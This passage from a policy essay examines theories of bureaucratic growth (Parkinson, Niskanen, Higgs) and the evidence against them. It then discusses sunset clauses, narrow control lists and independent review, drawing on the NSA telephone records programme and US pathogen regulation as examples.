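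Secrecy can also reduce the security it is meant to provide. According to FCW, the oversight office found that outdated classification policies were keeping critical information from other security agencies.

### Three theories of bureaucratic growth

The naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson argued in a satirical essay of 1955 that offices grow whether or not they have more to do. In his example, an overworked official avoids sharing the work with a colleague, who might become a rival for promotion, and asks instead for two subordinates, who keep each other in check. When each subordinate feels overworked, he gets two assistants too. Seven people then do the work of one, and all are busy because they write to each other and correct each other's drafts. Parkinson pointed out that the number of officials at Britain's Admiralty rose from 2,000 in 1914 to 3,569 in 1928, while the number of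 the navy's largest warships fell from 62 to 20.

The economist William Niskanen based a formal theory in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) on the assumption that officials want the largest budget they can get, since it brings them staff, pay and prestige. The legislature knows roughly what it would pay for the bureau's work, but only the bureau knows what the work costs. The bureau can therefore make a single offer of a set amount of work for a set budget.

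Suppose that every inspection costs $6,000. The first is worth $10,000 to the public, and each further one is worth $4 less than the one before. The legislature should stop at about 1,000 inspections, when another would be worth only what it costs. The public would then get $8 million of benefit for $6 million. But the bureau can propose 2,000 inspections for $12 million, and the legislature may accept because they are worth $12 million in total. The second thousand would cost $6 million but be worth only $4 million, which would cancel the $2 million gain from the first thousand.

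The economic historian Robert Higgs put more weight on emergencies. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argued that governments take on new powers during wars and depressions and give up only some of them afterwards, so each crisis leaves the state larger. The telephone records programme partly fits this pattern. At first the president authorised it for 30 to 45 days at a time. A secret court took over approval in 2006, and the programme continued until 2015.

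A control agency has another reason to expand. If it misses one attack, many people will blame it, but few will notice if it delays a thousand harmless orders. Officials who want to avoid blame will tend to add items to the control list and keep them there, even if they have no interest in a bigger budget.

### Evidence against the theories

Parkinson chose two years that suited his satirical point. The Admiralty of 1928 had to deal with submarines, aircraft and more complicated ships, so some of its new staff probably had real work. His other main example was the Colonial Office, which grew while the British Empire shrank. The government abolished it in a merger in 1966, eleven years after the essay.

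Niskanen's assumption about motives has not held up very well. The economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that the growth of a US federal agency had little effect on its employees' pay. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials often prefer a small office with interesting work close to ministers, and are happy to hand routine tasks to others. Niskanen later decided that officials try to maximise the money they can spend freely rather than the whole budget. Legislatures can also demand audits and compare a bureau's costs with those of similar bodies, so they are rarely as ignorant as his model requires.

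Higgs's ratchet has exceptions too. The Office of Price Administration, which rationed goods in the United States during the Second World War, closed in 1947. The federal government employed about two million civilians outside the postal service in both 1970 and 2020, although the population grew by about 60%. That comparison understates growth, because contractors now do much of the government's work.

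Agencies also close more often than their reputation for permanence suggests, though estimates differ widely. Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal organisations from 1923 still existed fifty years later. David Lewis found that 62% of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by 1997. Lewis's sample included many agencies that presidents or department heads had set up by order and their successors could easily remove, so an agency with its own statute is probably less likely to be closed.

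Control regimes for dangerous technology have often been understaffed. The IAEA has a flat budget and a growing workload, and the US export control bureau has fewer than 200 agents. CoCom cut its embargo list by more than half in the 1950s and eventually dissolved itself, but by Finan's estimate its controls cost American exporters billions of dollars a year, far more than the committee could have spent on staff. The number of officials is therefore a poor measure of a control regime's burden, much of which falls on companies and researchers.

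### Sunset clauses, narrow lists and independent review

A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep an institution that would normally continue by default. In 1978 Congress set a closing date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes, and the board closed on schedule at the start of 1985. Texas has reviewed its agencies this way since 1977 and has abolished or merged more than 80 of them, but most agencies survive their reviews.

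The law behind the telephone records programme also had a sunset clause. Such a deadline can force a decision, but legislators and the public need to know what they are deciding about. While the programme was running, Congress twice postponed the expiry date without changing the law, and the public did not know how the government was using it. After Snowden's disclosures, the next deadline, in June 2015, led Congress to replace bulk collection with a system in which telephone companies kept the records. The NSA stopped using even that system in 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020.

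A narrow list limits the burden because officials don't have to watch anything that isn't on it. The American list of dangerous pathogens grew from 42 entries in 1997 to 65 by 2015, mostly because Congress added threats to animals and plants. In 2009 an advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk, since the same rules applied to every pathogen on it. The government later put 13 of the most dangerous in a top tier with stricter security. Officials must review the whole list every two years and can add or remove entries. The tiers may have made research on the other pathogens cheaper, but there seems to be no study of this. A narrow list can also miss new threats, as the chemical weapons schedules missed Novichok.

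Independent review depends on reviewers who have access to secrets and hear more than one side. The court that approved the telephone records programme in 2006 heard only from government lawyers, and none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasoning until August 2013. The oversight board recommended letting outside lawyers argue the other side in important cases, and Congress created a panel of them in 2015. Independent reviewers can also be fragile. The board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, while the NSA was collecting the records, and its chairman took office only a week before the first news reports of the programme. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it too few members to issue new reports as a board.
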